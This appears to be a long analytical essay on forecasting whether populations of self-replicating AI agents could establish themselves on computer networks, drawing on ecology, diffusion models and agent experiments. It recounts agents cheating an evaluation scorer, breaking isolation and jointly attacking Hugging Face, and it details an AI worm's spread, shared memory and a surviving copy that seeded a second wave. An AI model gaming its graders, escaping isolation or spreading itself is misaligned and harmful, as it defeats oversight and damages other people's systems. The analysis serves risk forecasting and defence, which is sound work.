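The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how odd the resulting targets can be. OpenAI had set its agents cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the agents found ways to cheat, tried to get an automated evaluation system to accept the results, and attacked Hugging Face as part of their research into how that system worked. METR, which investigated at OpenAI's invitation, judged that the agents mainly sought to understand the evaluation's scorer. Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026)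 that she had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately. Instead, she found 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another, 700 of which had worked together on the attack.

The agents attacked a company that hosts AI models because of its connection with the test they were taking. A forecaster who, in June 2026, had ranked the world's computers by how much living space they offered AI agents, based on spare computing power and weak security, might well have ranked that company high, but for the wrong reason. If the useful information had been somewhere else, the agents would presumably have gone there, and the forecaster would not have foreseen it from the ranking.

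The concentration of agents on Hugging Face is also hard to explain by random arrival. If 700 agents had scattered at random over even a thousand sites, the average site would have received fewer than one. The agents were coordinating, though, so the attack wasn't the result of 700 independent decisions and may be more accurately counted as one.

I would put more weight on the scale of this incident than on the motive. The investigators had too much material to read by hand and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. Mother Jones reports that they noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any. The incident also provides no direct evidence about establishment, because it shows which target agents chose, not whether a population could have persisted there.

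### Defending one site can send arrivals to another

When arrivals choose their targets, the risk at one site depends on the defences at all the others. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how a defender with a limited budget should respond. Against chance events, the best policy is to concentrate resources on the sites where they have the highest impact, while against an adversary who chooses, it is to spread resources to reduce the potential damage at the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of allocating resources proportionally. The paper was written with terrorists in mind, but the same distinction applies to AI agents that choose their targets.

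In a simple example, 40 per cent of attempts succeed at each of two equally valuable sites, and a defender has twelve days of work to divide between them. Each day lowers the success rate by three percentage points at site A but by one point at site B, where the software is harder to fix. A blind arrival is equally likely to try either site, while a strategic arrival sees both success rates and picks the site with the higher one.

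| Days at A and B | Success rate at A | Success rate at B | Blind arrival | Strategic arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 0 | 4% | 40% | 22% | 40% |
| 6 and 6 | 22% | 34% | 28% | 34% |
| 3 and 9 | 31% | 31% | 31% | 31% |

If arrivals are blind, the defender should put all the work into A, which nearly halves their success. This plan achieves nothing against a strategic arrival, which goes to B instead. The defender's best option is then to make the two sites equally unattractive by spending most of the time at the site where the work is less effective.

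The strategic arrival in this example sees the defences perfectly and without using any time or resources. Real arrivals won't, so displacement will be less complete. In the earlier example of a unit that searches until it finds a weak site, if defenders repair half of the weak sites, 2.5 per cent of all sites are weak instead of 5 per cent.

- Blind arrivals succeed 2 per cent of the time instead of 3, a fall of a third.
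- A unit that runs a 3 per cent risk at each inspection succeeds 18 per cent of the time instead of 25, a fall of a bit more than a quarter.
- A unit that runs a risk of only 0.3 per cent succeeds 36 per cent of the time instead of 38, which is hardly a fall at all.

So repairs protect against planners nearly as well as against blind arrivals if searching is dangerous, and hardly at all if it is safe. In this example, the defenders would do much better to make inspection riskier for planners. Raising the risk from 0.3 to 3 per cent, with no repairs, lowers the unit from 38 to 25 per cent. I'm not sure how far this generalises, but it suggests that a forecaster should ask how often defenders notice agents that are only looking around, which the baseline leaves out.

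Spreading defences well also requires knowing what the arrivals value. Golany and colleagues use "most vulnerable" for the site where the adversary can do the most damage, and before July 2026 it would have been hard to foresee that an OpenAI cybersecurity test might endanger Hugging Face.

### When a few more random starts do just as well

There is a serious argument from economics that this attention to targets is misplaced. Economists have long studied how to choose "seeds", the first people to tell about a new product or loan programme, so that word spreads as widely as possible. *Just a Few Seeds More* (Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, 2025) shows that in a standard model of diffusion, a slightly larger group of seeds chosen at random tends to reach more people than the best-chosen group, unless even the best-chosen group doesn't reach many.

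In Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi's model, each newly informed person gets one chance to tell each neighbour and succeeds with a fixed probability. A draft of their paper (2018) explains the result with a star-shaped network, in which one central person knows everybody and the others know only the centre. If each attempt to pass on the news succeeds half the time, telling the centre informs about half of the network. Telling one random person informs only about a quarter on average, because half the time the news never reaches the centre. But with five random people, the chance that at least one of them tells the centre is 1 − (1/2)^5, or 97 per cent, so telling them informs about 97 per cent as many people as telling the centre directly.

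The centre is easy to reach because it has so many neighbours. Something similar happens in less artificial networks. If each informed person tells more than one other on average, the news can reach one very large group of people linked by successful conversations. A seed anywhere in this group eventually informs all of it. When each person tells 1.5 others on average in a large random network, the group contains about 58 per cent of the population, so seven random seeds all miss it only about twice in a thousand tries. In simulations with 1,000 people, Akbarpour and colleagues found that seven random seeds reached at least 95 per cent as many people as five perfect ones. The comparison favoured the perfect seeds, because the simulated planner chose them knowing in advance which conversations would succeed.

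If each person tells at most one other on average, the news dies out after reaching a tiny share of a large network, wherever it starts. Targeting still increases its reach in relative terms, but the absolute gain is small.

For AI agents, this would mean that a population able to spread well from machine to machine needs little skill in choosing where to start, so a forecaster would be wrong to take comfort from agents choosing their targets poorly. I think this is right, but several of the model's assumptions could fail.

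Most importantly, a seed in the diffusion model always takes hold. In the site example, 97 per cent of blind arrivals fail, and it took ten of them, more than "a few", to match one well-informed unit. A badly placed seed can still pass the news to somebody better placed, but a unit that fails at a poor site has no second chance. Random seeding is therefore a good guide to what happens after a population is established, but a poor guide to whether it becomes established.

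Random seeds also do badly if people adopt something only after several of their neighbours have. Scattered seeds rarely share a neighbour, so they may fail to convince anyone where a cluster of seeds would succeed. Akbarpour and colleagues cite a field experiment that points to this pattern. In 200 villages in Malawi, researchers varied which farmers first learned a new technique. The technique spread very little beyond those farmers, though somewhat more often where the researchers had used the social network to choose them. Targeting matters for the same reason if several AI units have to work on a site together before any can settle there.

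Choosing targets helps most in the early rounds. In simulations on the social networks of Indian villages, random seeding needed up to about 15 extra seeds to match chosen targets when only the first one or two rounds counted, but fewer than nine when three or more did. If defenders respond within a few rounds, a good starting point matters more than the long-run result suggests.

Extra seeds also have to take little effort and carry little risk. In a village, telling two more people takes almost no effort, and nobody raises the alarm. An AI agent that makes ten clumsy attempts instead of one careful one may alert the defenders nine times before it succeeds. But the attempts might use so few of the agent's resources that the failures hardly matter. Whether a forecaster should worry more about agents that choose well or agents that are merely numerous depends on how much failed attempts set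 an agent back, and I know of no measurement that settles this.

Random choice works less well for defenders than for attackers. Akbarpour and colleagues point out that picking central people can be essential when the aim is to stop something from spreading, for example by vaccination. In the star network, protecting five random people leaves the spread almost unchanged, while protecting the centre stops it completely.

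## Replace independent attempts with attempts that learn

The baseline formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives every attempt the same chance of success. If units remember what went wrong last time, the tenth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. It may also be much less likely to succeed, because defenders can learn from failed attempts too. A forecaster can allow for both by giving each attempt its own probability of success.

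### A separate chance for every attempt

Let p_i be the chance that attempt number i succeeds, given that all earlier attempts have failed. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_k), so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − Π(1 − p_i)

The symbol Π means that we multiply the terms for attempts 1 to k. If every p_i equals p, this is the baseline formula again. Because each p_i already takes the earlier failures into account, the formula is exact even when attempts depend on one another, but the p_i are hard to estimate.

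In the four invented cases below, a population makes ten attempts at one site, and the first attempt has a 5 per cent chance.

| What happens | Chance on attempt 1 | Chance on attempt 10 | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts are independent | 5% | 5% | 40% |
| Half of all sites are hopeless, and attempts at the rest succeed 10% of the time | 5% | 2.8% | 33% |
| Units learn, and gain one percentage point per attempt | 5% | 14% | 63% |
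| Defenders react, and halve the chance after each failure | 5% | 0.01% | 10% |

When half of the sites are hopeless, the chance of success falls from one attempt to the next, even if the site and the units stay the same, because each failure makes it more likely that the site is hopeless. After nine failures, the chance that it is one of the better sites has dropped from 50 to 28 per cent. A falling success rate is therefore not enough to show that defenders are reacting.

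When defenders halve the chance of success each time, persistence helps the units little. However many attempts they make, the chance of at least one success is at most the sum of the p_i, which is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... = 10 per cent. Repeated introductions are certain to succeed eventually only if the sum of the p_i grows without limit.

The effects of learning and defenders' reactions can also offset each other. Suppose the units' chance of success rises by one percentage point per attempt, as before, but each failure has a 10 per cent chance of alerting defenders, who then shut out all further attempts. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then 41 per cent, almost the same as in the baseline. A forecaster who used the baseline would get this overall chance about right while missing both processes, and would badly underestimate the chance of success if the defenders stopped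 watching.

### Trying again, trying something else and correcting a mistake

A population that succeeds after many failures has not necessarily learned, though people often describe it that way. Suppose a unit at some site could try twenty methods, exactly one of which works, and has time for ten attempts.

- If it picks one method and repeats it, its chance of success is 5 per cent, however often it tries.
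- If it picks a method at random each time, its chance is 40 per cent.
- If it remembers which methods have failed and doesn't try them again, its chance is 50 per cent.
- If each failure also tells it which half of the remaining methods contains the right one, it is certain to succeed by the fifth attempt.

Repeating the same attempt adds nothing here, but varying it at random helps a lot, even though the unit learns nothing between attempts. Ruling out failed methods is a weak form of learning, and it adds little to random variation when there are many methods and few attempts. The large gain comes from diagnosis, in which the unit works out why an attempt failed and corrects the error.

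A forecaster needs to know whether a population relies on random variation or diagnosis, because their success depends on different things. Random variation works better with more attempts, so success depends on how many units the population has. Diagnosis needs failures that reveal their cause. A defender who conceals why attempts fail would not affect a unit that chooses at random, but would leave the diagnosing unit able only to rule out methods it has tried, cutting its chance of success from certainty to 50 per cent.

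Totals can't distinguish these processes, but success rates by attempt number might. At a single site, random variation gives a flat rate and diagnosis gives a rising one. Pooling different sites makes the comparison misleading. Suppose that attempts at half of all sites succeed 60 per cent of the time, while attempts at the other half start at 5 per cent and gain two percentage points with each failure. The success rate across the unsettled sites falls from 33 per cent on the first attempt to 23 on the second and 17 on the third, even though the units are learning, because the easy sites drop out early. A better test is to run the same population twice, once with its memory intact and once with its memory wiped after every attempt.

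### When units share what they learn

When units share memory, they can all learn from one unit's failure. Suppose ten units each face a different site, all ten sites run the same software, and the same one of twenty methods works at each. If each unit works alone and never repeats a failed method, it needs 10.5 attempts on average, or 105 for all ten units. If the units share their results and divide the methods between them, they test ten methods in the first round and, if none of those works, the other ten in the second. Once one unit finds the right method, the rest use it in the next round. Together they need 24 attempts on average, and all of them settle by the third round.

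But a shared memory can spread a false lesson as easily as a true one. Suppose that the right method fails one time in five because of a slip in carrying it out, and that units never return to a method they have seen fail. If ten units work alone, on average eight succeed, and the chance that all ten give up on the right method is about one in ten million. If they share a memory, a slip the first time any unit tries the method rules it out for everybody. If that first try works, they all keep using the method despite later slips. On average eight still succeed, but there is now a 20 per cent chance that none does. In this example, sharing makes the population much faster but also more likely to fail completely.

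Designers don't have to provide the shared memory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 worked together even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another.

### A worm with a memory

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on a population of this kind. The group, led by researchers at the University of Toronto, built a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from one machine to another. Earlier worms carried a fixed set of methods and stopped spreading once defenders fixed the flaws those methods relied on. The Toronto worm uses a language model to work out an approach to each machine it reaches, and the model is small enough to run on a single high-end graphics processor.

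Guan and colleagues released one agent into a sealed virtual network of 33 machines, left it for seven days without human help, and repeated this 15 times. The researchers had deliberately given every machine at least one weakness. On average, the agent and its copies gained full control of 23.1 machines and replicated to 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent of the network. They took about five days to reach half of the machines. The longest chains of copies reached seven generations.

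Most individual attempts failed, despite these totals. Attempts to gain control succeeded 44 per cent of the time, and the worm then installed a working copy on 88 per cent of the machines it controlled. In *Import AI 467*, an AI newsletter, Jack Clark multiplies the rates for finding a weakness, using it and replicating to get a success rate of roughly 37 per cent for a complete attempt. This rate is the closer match to q, the chance in the birth-death calculation that an attempt produces a new unit. The experiment had no active defenders to remove units, so it provides no estimate of the loss rate.

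Each copy reserved a machine before starting on it so that two copies wouldn't duplicate the work. New copies inherited a list of the remaining machines, and when one copy found a password, the others could use it.

An accident showed how much this sharing could help the worm spread. In one run, which Guan and colleagues left out of their results, they had mistakenly packed a file of administrator passwords for the test network with the worm. The agents found the file, shared the passwords and spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers stopped every agent except one they had overlooked. That agent still had the passwords and passed them on to its new copies, and a second wave followed.

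In the baseline, a population that defenders have cut back to a single unit has the same prospects as a single new arrival. In this run, the survivor had much better prospects than the agent that began it, because the survivor kept what the whole population had discovered. One accidental run isn't enough to estimate how often this would happen, but it suggests that a forecaster should consider what information the remaining units have as well as how many remain.

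### How much did the worm learn?

Guan and colleagues credit the worm's persistence mainly to variation. When an attack on a machine failed, different copies of the worm tried again, each with a fresh line of reasoning, until one succeeded. The worm also corrected itself by recording failed approaches, checking new plans against that record, and moving on to another explanation of a machine's weakness after several failures in a row.

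Much of this correction came from software the researchers built around the model. Guan and colleagues report that small language models tend to go back to approaches that have already failed, and that their own model would persist with hopeless ones if nothing stopped it, so they designed the software to force it to try something else. A forecaster who knew only that the worm "adapts" might credit the model with an ability that belonged largely to the software. This is little comfort, though, because anyone who builds a worm can add such software.

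The published counts for each machine allow a rough check on the role of retries. They add up to 337 successes in 996 attempts, or 34 per cent. Averaging the separate rates of the 33 machines gives about 45 per cent, so the published 44 per cent probably gives each machine equal weight. The pooled figure is lower because the difficult machines received more attempts.

Fifteen runs on 33 machines allow at most 495 first attempts, so more than half of the 996 attempts must have been retries. Assume that the worm learned nothing, and that each machine had a fixed success rate equal to its share of successful attempts. If the worm tried every machine at least once, first attempts would capture about 14 machines per run, and retries would add about eight. Repeated attempts without any learning could therefore account for all the captures. The worm may still have learned, because the fixed rates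 were calculated from the same totals and were bound to reproduce them. A machine that was captured ten times in 33 attempts might have had a constant rate of 30 per cent, or a rate that began at 15 per cent and rose.

To choose between these explanations, we would need success rates by attempt number, or runs with the memory switched off. Guan and colleagues report neither, so the only evidence comes from the failures. In about two-thirds of the failed attempts to gain control, the worm had identified the right weakness and a suitable technique but made an error carrying it out. A new attempt can avoid such an error by luck. The worm also made little progress on the hardest machines. Four of the 33 accounted for 222 of the 996 attempts but only ten successes. If the copies had learned much from one another's failures, they should have done better there, although they had little time to learn,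 with fewer than four attempts per machine in each run.

Variation between retries probably contributed much more than learning across attempts. The worm could also learn within an attempt, because it queried its model hundreds of times for each machine and changed its approach as it went. A single "attempt" in the counts therefore contained many smaller tries. If the worm corrected an error halfway through, that correction is already included in the 44 per cent and does not appear as a rise from one attempt to the next. A forecaster who started from the 44 per cent and added a generous allowance for learning could count some of the same learning twice.

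Failures sometimes also made later attempts harder. Guan and colleagues list cases in which the worm did everything correctly but the machine had stopped responding, probably because an earlier copy of the worm had damaged it. The chance of success can therefore fall after a failure even when nobody is defending the site.

Using one average rate for every machine would also make the forecast too high. With four attempts per machine at 44 per cent, the worm would be expected to capture about 30 of the 33. With each machine's own rate, the expected number is about 25. Further retries would widen the gap for a while, because the forecast based on the average rate would soon approach all 33, while the machine captured only once in 54 attempts would take many more attempts to capture.

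The worm also learned from what people published. Three machines had flaws that researchers made public in April and May 2026, after the language model's training had ended. With access to published information about these flaws, the worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. In a forecast, p can therefore jump for every unit on the day someone publishes a new flaw, even if no unit has failed first. It falls again as defenders install the repair.

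### What might differ on a real network

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their network favoured the worm. Every machine was vulnerable and could reach every other, and there was no antivirus software or active defence. Their 44 per cent is therefore a success rate against vulnerable machines. If only one machine in twenty were vulnerable and the worm chose machines at random, the rate would drop to about 2 per cent. A worm that inspected machines first would do better, but the experiment didn't test how well it could find a few vulnerable machines among many secure ones.

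The absence of defenders also affects the p_i, because a copy that failed could try again the next day without anyone having changed a password or disconnected the machine. The experiment therefore included a version of the case where units learn, but not the case where defenders react. The worm took five days to reach half of the network, which would give alert defenders a long time to respond. However, the researchers had deliberately left out concealment features, which a malicious designer would include.

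The researchers also supplied the computing power. To run 15 networks at once, they ran the worm's language model on a shared pool of processors, so the main runs didn't test whether the population could supply its own. In a separate trial, the agent started with full access to machines that had suitable processors, and it set up its own model and a working copy in 69 per cent of 32 attempts. This makes a self-supporting population plausible, but the trial didn't test how long one would last once the owners noticed that somebody else was using their processors.

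Security professionals have raised similar doubts. In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, Trevor Horwitz, the head of information security at TrustNet, says that inconsistent settings, old systems and security tools make spread harder in real company networks than in a laboratory. He expects attackers to use AI for parts of an attack before they release anything like the Toronto worm. Mike Wilkes of Aikido Security thinks security teams needn't panic, but he points out that large companies tend to be careless about the things this worm exploits, such as weak passwords and forgotten devices. Both men work for companies that sell security services, and neither offers a measurement.

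The mess Horwitz describes could slow the worm or help it. It would hinder a program that expects every machine to look alike, but this worm is best at dealing with unfamiliar machines. The security tools he mentions seem a stronger reason to expect slower spread. Spread could also be faster, because the model was small and dated from 2025, and most of its failures were errors in execution, which better models should make less often. So the 44 per cent is neither an upper nor a lower limit for real networks.

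### Learning by birds and by the people who move them

Biologists have long suspected that cleverer animals make better invaders. In 2005, ecologists studying 645 introductions of 195 bird species found that species with larger brains for their body size established more often, even after allowing for the effort people put into introducing them. *Smart Moves* reports the same overall pattern in amphibians and reptiles, although in Australasia the species with smaller brains did better.

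Other evidence is less favourable. According to Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species*, an analysis of 133 introductions of 17 fish species found no effect of brain size. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* compared 121 bird families and found that those with larger brains were no more likely to have colonised islands. Island birds tend to have larger brains than their mainland relatives, but the difference seems to have evolved mainly after they arrived.

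Brain size is also a doubtful measure of whether an animal can change its behaviour, which is what matters here. Wang and Liu (2021), in *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions*, used a more direct measure, the number of published reports of a species eating a new food or using a new feeding technique. They compared these counts with the fate of 12,269 introduced populations of 247 species. Species with more reported innovations established more often, and only the number of founders was a better predictor. New techniques mattered somewhat more than new foods. Among the 144 species with brain measurements, innovation and brain size were unrelated.

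This is decent evidence that flexible behaviour helps birds settle, though it is only a correlation. About 81 per cent of the populations in the data had succeeded, which suggests that many failures went unrecorded. Birdwatchers may also report more innovations in species they see often.

The larger problem for a forecaster is that all of these studies compare species. They suggest that p is higher for more inventive species, but not that it rises from one introduction to the next. Birds that starve after release can't warn the birds in the next shipment. The bird evidence therefore helps estimate how a unit's general ability affects the starting value of p, but is of little use for estimating learning across attempts.

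The people who release animals are a closer parallel, because they survive a failed release and can plan the next one. Conservationists often move threatened animals to a new site, which is called translocation. They rarely know beforehand how well the animals will breed there, and the only sure way to find out is to move some. Rout, Hauser and Possingham (2009), in *Optimal Adaptive Management for the Translocation of a Threatened Species*, worked out when such an experiment is worth the risk of losing animals.

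They used stochastic dynamic programming, which starts with the final decision and works backwards. It finds the best choice for the last year in every situation that might have arisen by then, then the best choice for the year before, assuming the manager will choose well afterwards, and so on back to the present. Because the calculation includes what the manager would learn from a release, it can recommend a release that looks like a poor choice for the current year.

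As a simplified example, suppose a group of animals produces 10 young a year at its old site. At a new site it would produce either 4 or 14, with equal probability, and one year there would show which. Moving the animals back causes no losses.

If only one year remains, the group should stay, since staying yields 10 young and moving yields nine on average. With two years left, staying yields 20. Moving yields nine in the first year. In the second year, the manager keeps the animals at the new site if it is good and returns them if it is poor. That yields 12 on average, for a total of 21. On average, moving produces one fewer young animal than staying in the first year and two more in the second.

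If the old site produced 13 young a year instead of ten, the experiment would be worthwhile only with at least ten years left. If the manager already knew that the new site would produce nine, the experiment would never be worthwhile. These results agree with those of Rout and colleagues, who found that learning is worthwhile more often when managers know little about the new site, when the population at the original site grows slowly, and when plenty of time remains.

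AI units that plan across many attempts may likewise try unfamiliar sites where they expect to fail more often, because the results will improve later choices. A low early success rate could then reflect exploration, and a forecaster who projected it forward would underestimate later success. Units that expect defenders to shut them down soon have less reason to explore, so frequent shutdowns could slow learning as well as reduce numbers, unless the units pass on their results. If they do, the value of exploring depends on how long the shared memory survives, which may be much longer than the life of any one unit.

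## Decide how many must arrive together

In the formulas used so far, smaller groups are less likely to succeed, but there is no critical size. Some populations do have a critical size, below which they shrink on average and above which they grow. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after the zoologist Warder Clyde Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish exposed to colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone.

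Suppose a species has a critical size of 50, and 200 founders set out for 20 equally good sites. If they disperse at random, about ten reach each site. The chance that any site receives 50 is practically zero, so all 20 populations will probably die out. A planner that knows the critical size can send 100 founders to each of two sites, and both populations will probably grow. A forecaster who knows only that 200 founders are on their way can't tell which outcome to expect.

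### Telling a threshold from bad luck

Larger groups are less likely to die out by chance even if there is no threshold, so higher success among larger founding groups is not evidence of one.

*Probing the role of propagule pressure, stochasticity, and Allee effects* (Williams, Brockerhoff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes component Allee effects from demographic ones. In a component effect, some part of an individual's success, such as finding a mate or escaping predators, improves with numbers, while in a demographic effect the population's growth rate per head does. A component effect doesn't always produce a demographic one, because animals in a sparse population may struggle to find mates but have more food each. A demographic effect is strong if growth per head is negative in the smallest populations, and weak if growth there is slower but still positive.

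Growth per head is the better measure. If group size matters only through chance, groups of four grow as fast per head on average as groups of forty, although outcomes vary more among the smaller groups. Under a demographic Allee effect, average growth per head is lower in groups of four.

### How collaboration could create a threshold for AI agents

Crawley and Tanaka derive a threshold for AI units from collaboration, not from a need for mates. They start with units that work alone, as in the baseline:

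τ × dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

Here dN/dt is the rate at which the population changes. Whether it is positive doesn't depend on N, because doubling the population doubles both additions and losses.

In the collaborative version, all N units work on one shared attempt in each interval. If it succeeds, each of them can add κ units on average:

τ × dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

The population now grows when p(N) is greater than μ/κ, and p(N) depends on how many units take part.

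| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of active units | Varies |
| τ | Average duration of an attempt | One interval |
| q | Chance that a unit working alone succeeds | Not needed |
| p(N) | Chance that a joint attempt by N units succeeds | Varies |
| κ | Units added per existing unit after a success | 1 |
| μ | Share of existing units lost in one interval | 0.20 |
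| p_crit | Success rate at which additions equal losses, μ/κ | 0.20 |
| N_ref | Size of a group that somebody has tested | 16 |
| p_ref | Success rate of the tested group | 0.10 |
| β | Collaboration gain, or how fast failures decline as the group grows | 0.035 |

The example comes from Crawley and Tanaka, who fix only the ratio of μ to κ. The separate values of 1 and 0.20 are illustrative.

To find how p(N) rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. They assume that each small increase in the depth of the search, d, resolves the same fraction of the cases that are still failing. The chance of failure then declines exponentially with depth, at a rate ρ:

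1 − p = (1 − p_ref) × e^(−ρ(d − d_ref))

But each extra level multiplies the number of paths by B, so the work required grows as B^d. If N units do N times the work of one, the extra depth they can reach is ln(N/N_ref)/ln B. Putting this into the formula for failure gives:

p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N/N_ref)^(−β), where β = ρ/ln B

With β at 0.035, doubling the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−0.035), or 0.976. Collaboration therefore helps only a little in this example. Setting p(N) equal to p_crit gives the critical size:

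N_crit = N_ref × [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

In the example, this is 16 × (0.90/0.80)^(1/0.035), or about 463 units. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see a success rate of 10 per cent, half of what the population needs to replace its losses. It might conclude that the model was safe, even though a population of 500 copies would grow.

### One group of 1,000 or ten groups of 100

Suppose there are 1,000 units. If they all work together, a joint attempt succeeds 22.1 per cent of the time, and the population grows by about 2 per cent per interval. If they form ten separate groups of 100, each group's attempts succeed 15.6 per cent of the time, and the group shrinks by about 4 per cent per interval. The pooled population doubles in about 23 intervals, while each small group halves in about 13.

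If β doubles to 0.07, the threshold drops to about 86, so the groups of 100 grow too. Pooling then speeds up their growth, but they no longer need it to grow.

The threshold is this sensitive because the formula raises a ratio to the power 1/β, which is almost 29 in the example. Other inputs matter just as much. If the tested group of 16 succeeded 15 per cent of the time instead of 10, the threshold would be about 90. If defenders raised the loss rate from 20 to 25 per cent, the threshold would be about 2,900.

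The length of an attempt also has a large effect on the threshold, because μ measures losses per attempt. If attempts took half as long and defenders removed units at the same speed, losses per attempt would fall from 20 to about 10.6 per cent, and the threshold would fall from 463 to 19. Forecasters should therefore expect a lower threshold when agents get faster, even if they don't become more successful.

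### What the threshold assumes

The formula depends most on the assumption that a success adds units in proportion to the population. Crawley and Tanaka have in mind a shared gate. Once somebody opens it, every unit can go through and add others in parallel. But a success might instead make room for a fixed number of new units, say 100, however many units worked on it. A population of 16 would then gain ten units per interval on average and lose about three, while a population of 1,000 would gain 22 and lose 200. The threshold would disappear, because small populations would grow and large ones would shrink towards about 73 units. Before using the formula, a forecaster therefore needs evidence that one success can benefit the whole population.

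The loss rate may also depend on population size. In the example, the population of 1,000 pooled units would shrink if its size attracted enough attention to raise the loss rate from 20 to 23 per cent. A larger group could instead have a lower loss rate if it overwhelmed the people trying to shut it down.

With joint attempts, the average population is also an especially poor guide to what usually happens, because a few very lucky populations pull it up while most shrink. Every unit gains or loses at the same time, so 1,000 units become 1,800 after a success and 800 after a failure. In about 39 per cent of cases the first four attempts all fail, which leaves about 410 units, below the threshold.

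A population that multiplies by 1.8 after a success and by 0.8 after a failure needs to succeed about 27.5 per cent of the time, rather than 20 per cent, to avoid shrinking in the long run. It reaches that rate only at about 7,800 units. The gap between the two rates depends on how much the population changes after each success or failure. If κ and μ were both a tenth as large, their ratio and the official threshold would stay the same, but a typical population would need only about 615 units to avoid shrinking in the long run.

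Small groups can also survive by luck. About one time in twenty, at least one of the ten groups of 100 succeeds in its first three attempts and passes 463. So the threshold is better understood as the size around which the odds change than as a strict minimum.

### How much do agents gain from working together?

Nobody has published a value of β for the task of adding units to a population. As the nearest substitute, Crawley and Tanaka used results that OpenAI had published for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. Their fits give values of β from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model was allowed. With the other numbers in the example unchanged, the threshold could then be anywhere from about 88 to about 1,780. Each fit uses only three group sizes, and Crawley and Tanaka warn against extrapolating from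 them. β also depends on the task, since the values for the same agents were much higher on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, where they ranged from 0.113 to 0.328.

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) tested much larger groups with *Agensh*, a system in which agents choose their own subtasks, share findings and merge their work without a central coordinator. The agents had six hours to rebuild complex software from scratch without internet access, and their score was the share of tests the rebuilt software passed. On the benchmark's five hardest tasks, the average score was 19.3 per cent with one agent, 20.7 with eight, 26.5 with 32 and 28.8 with 128. On one task, rebuilding the document converter pandoc, Zhan and colleagues went up to 1,024 agents, and the score rose from 33.9 to 55.1 per cent.

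If we treat these scores as success rates, the five tasks give a β of about 0.026 between one agent and 128, and pandoc gives about 0.056 between one and 1,024. Both are close to the range from SEC-Bench Pro. But β varied with group size, from about 0.008 between one agent and eight to about 0.055 between eight and 32. In the example, the smaller value gives a threshold of 26 million units and the larger gives 135, so a laboratory that tested only small groups could misjudge the threshold by a factor of more than 100,000. The scores also measure the share of tests passed, not the chance that a whole attempt succeeds, and rebuilding software may be easier to divide up than settling a new site.

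The larger groups were also faster. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed 30 per cent of the tests when Zhan and colleagues checked after half an hour, while 32 agents took an hour and eight took an hour and a half. If larger groups also finished attempts to add units sooner, they would have fewer losses during each attempt as well as a higher chance of success. Crawley and Tanaka's model omits the effect of speed because it holds the duration of each attempt fixed.

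More agents don't always help, though. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The largest gain over a single agent was 81 per cent, for centrally coordinated teams doing financial analysis. The largest loss was 70 per cent, for teams whose agents worked independently on a planning task. Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on that task, because each step depended on the ones before it. Teams also tended to do worse where a single agent already succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time.

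Adding a unit also takes a series of dependent steps, which suggests that β might be small or even negative. If it were negative, pooling would make larger groups do worse. But Kim and colleagues gave a team the same total computing budget as a single agent, so each member had less to work with, while Zhan and colleagues gave every agent the full six hours. The second arrangement is probably closer to a growing population, in which each new unit brings its own computing power, as long as the population can keep paying for that power or keep its access to it.

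Because small groups are such a poor guide, Crawley and Tanaka propose "population pacing", in which laboratories would enlarge their test populations step by step, measure how success changes at each size, and estimate the threshold again for every new generation of models. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, while its published multi-agent results on cybersecurity go up to only 16 agents.

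### What choosing the group size adds

The Crawley–Tanaka model includes collaboration but no foresight. All units join every attempt, in a single group, whether or not they could expect to succeed. A planner could compare group sizes first, and the most obvious use of that ability is to combine groups that would each be too small. (It could also wait until enough units had gathered, which is a question of timing.)

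A planner could also avoid groups that are too big. In one variant of the model, units get in one another's way, and the useful work they do together peaks at 1,500 units. A population then grows only if it has between about 760 and 2,610 units. A single group of 5,000 would shrink, but a planner could divide it into three groups of about 1,670, all of which would grow. Crawley and Tanaka write that if surplus units can sit idle or form independent groups, a model in which useful work levels off is more suitable than one in which it declines.

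Sharing the benefits of success would help even more than pooling the effort. Suppose the ten groups of 100 try ten different sites of unrelated difficulty, and any group's success benefits all 1,000 units. At least one group then succeeds in 82 per cent of intervals, compared with 22 per cent when all the units work on one site. The small groups in the original example shrink mainly because a success helps only the group that achieved it. A population that can share its gains can do better by working apart, and a forecaster who assumed that scattered groups are harmless would be badly wrong.

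All of this requires the planner to know roughly where the threshold is, and agents have no more data on β than anyone else. If β were 0.025, the threshold would be about 1,780. A planner that believed it needed 463 units and pooled 1,000 would then only slow their decline.

The main change for forecasters is that with planners they need to count the units that could join forces, rather than the size of the groups that actually reach each site, as they would with blind arrivals. The number that could join forces may be far larger than any group seen so far.

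### Few large releases or many small ones

People face the same choice in biological control, where they release insects to suppress pests and weeds. They have a limited number of insects and must decide how many to release in each place.

Shea and Possingham (2000), in *Optimal release strategies for biological control agents*, looked for the best number and size of releases when time and insects are limited. They used the same backward calculation that Rout and colleagues later applied to threatened species. The best choice depends on the current state of the programme and on how likely small releases are to establish.

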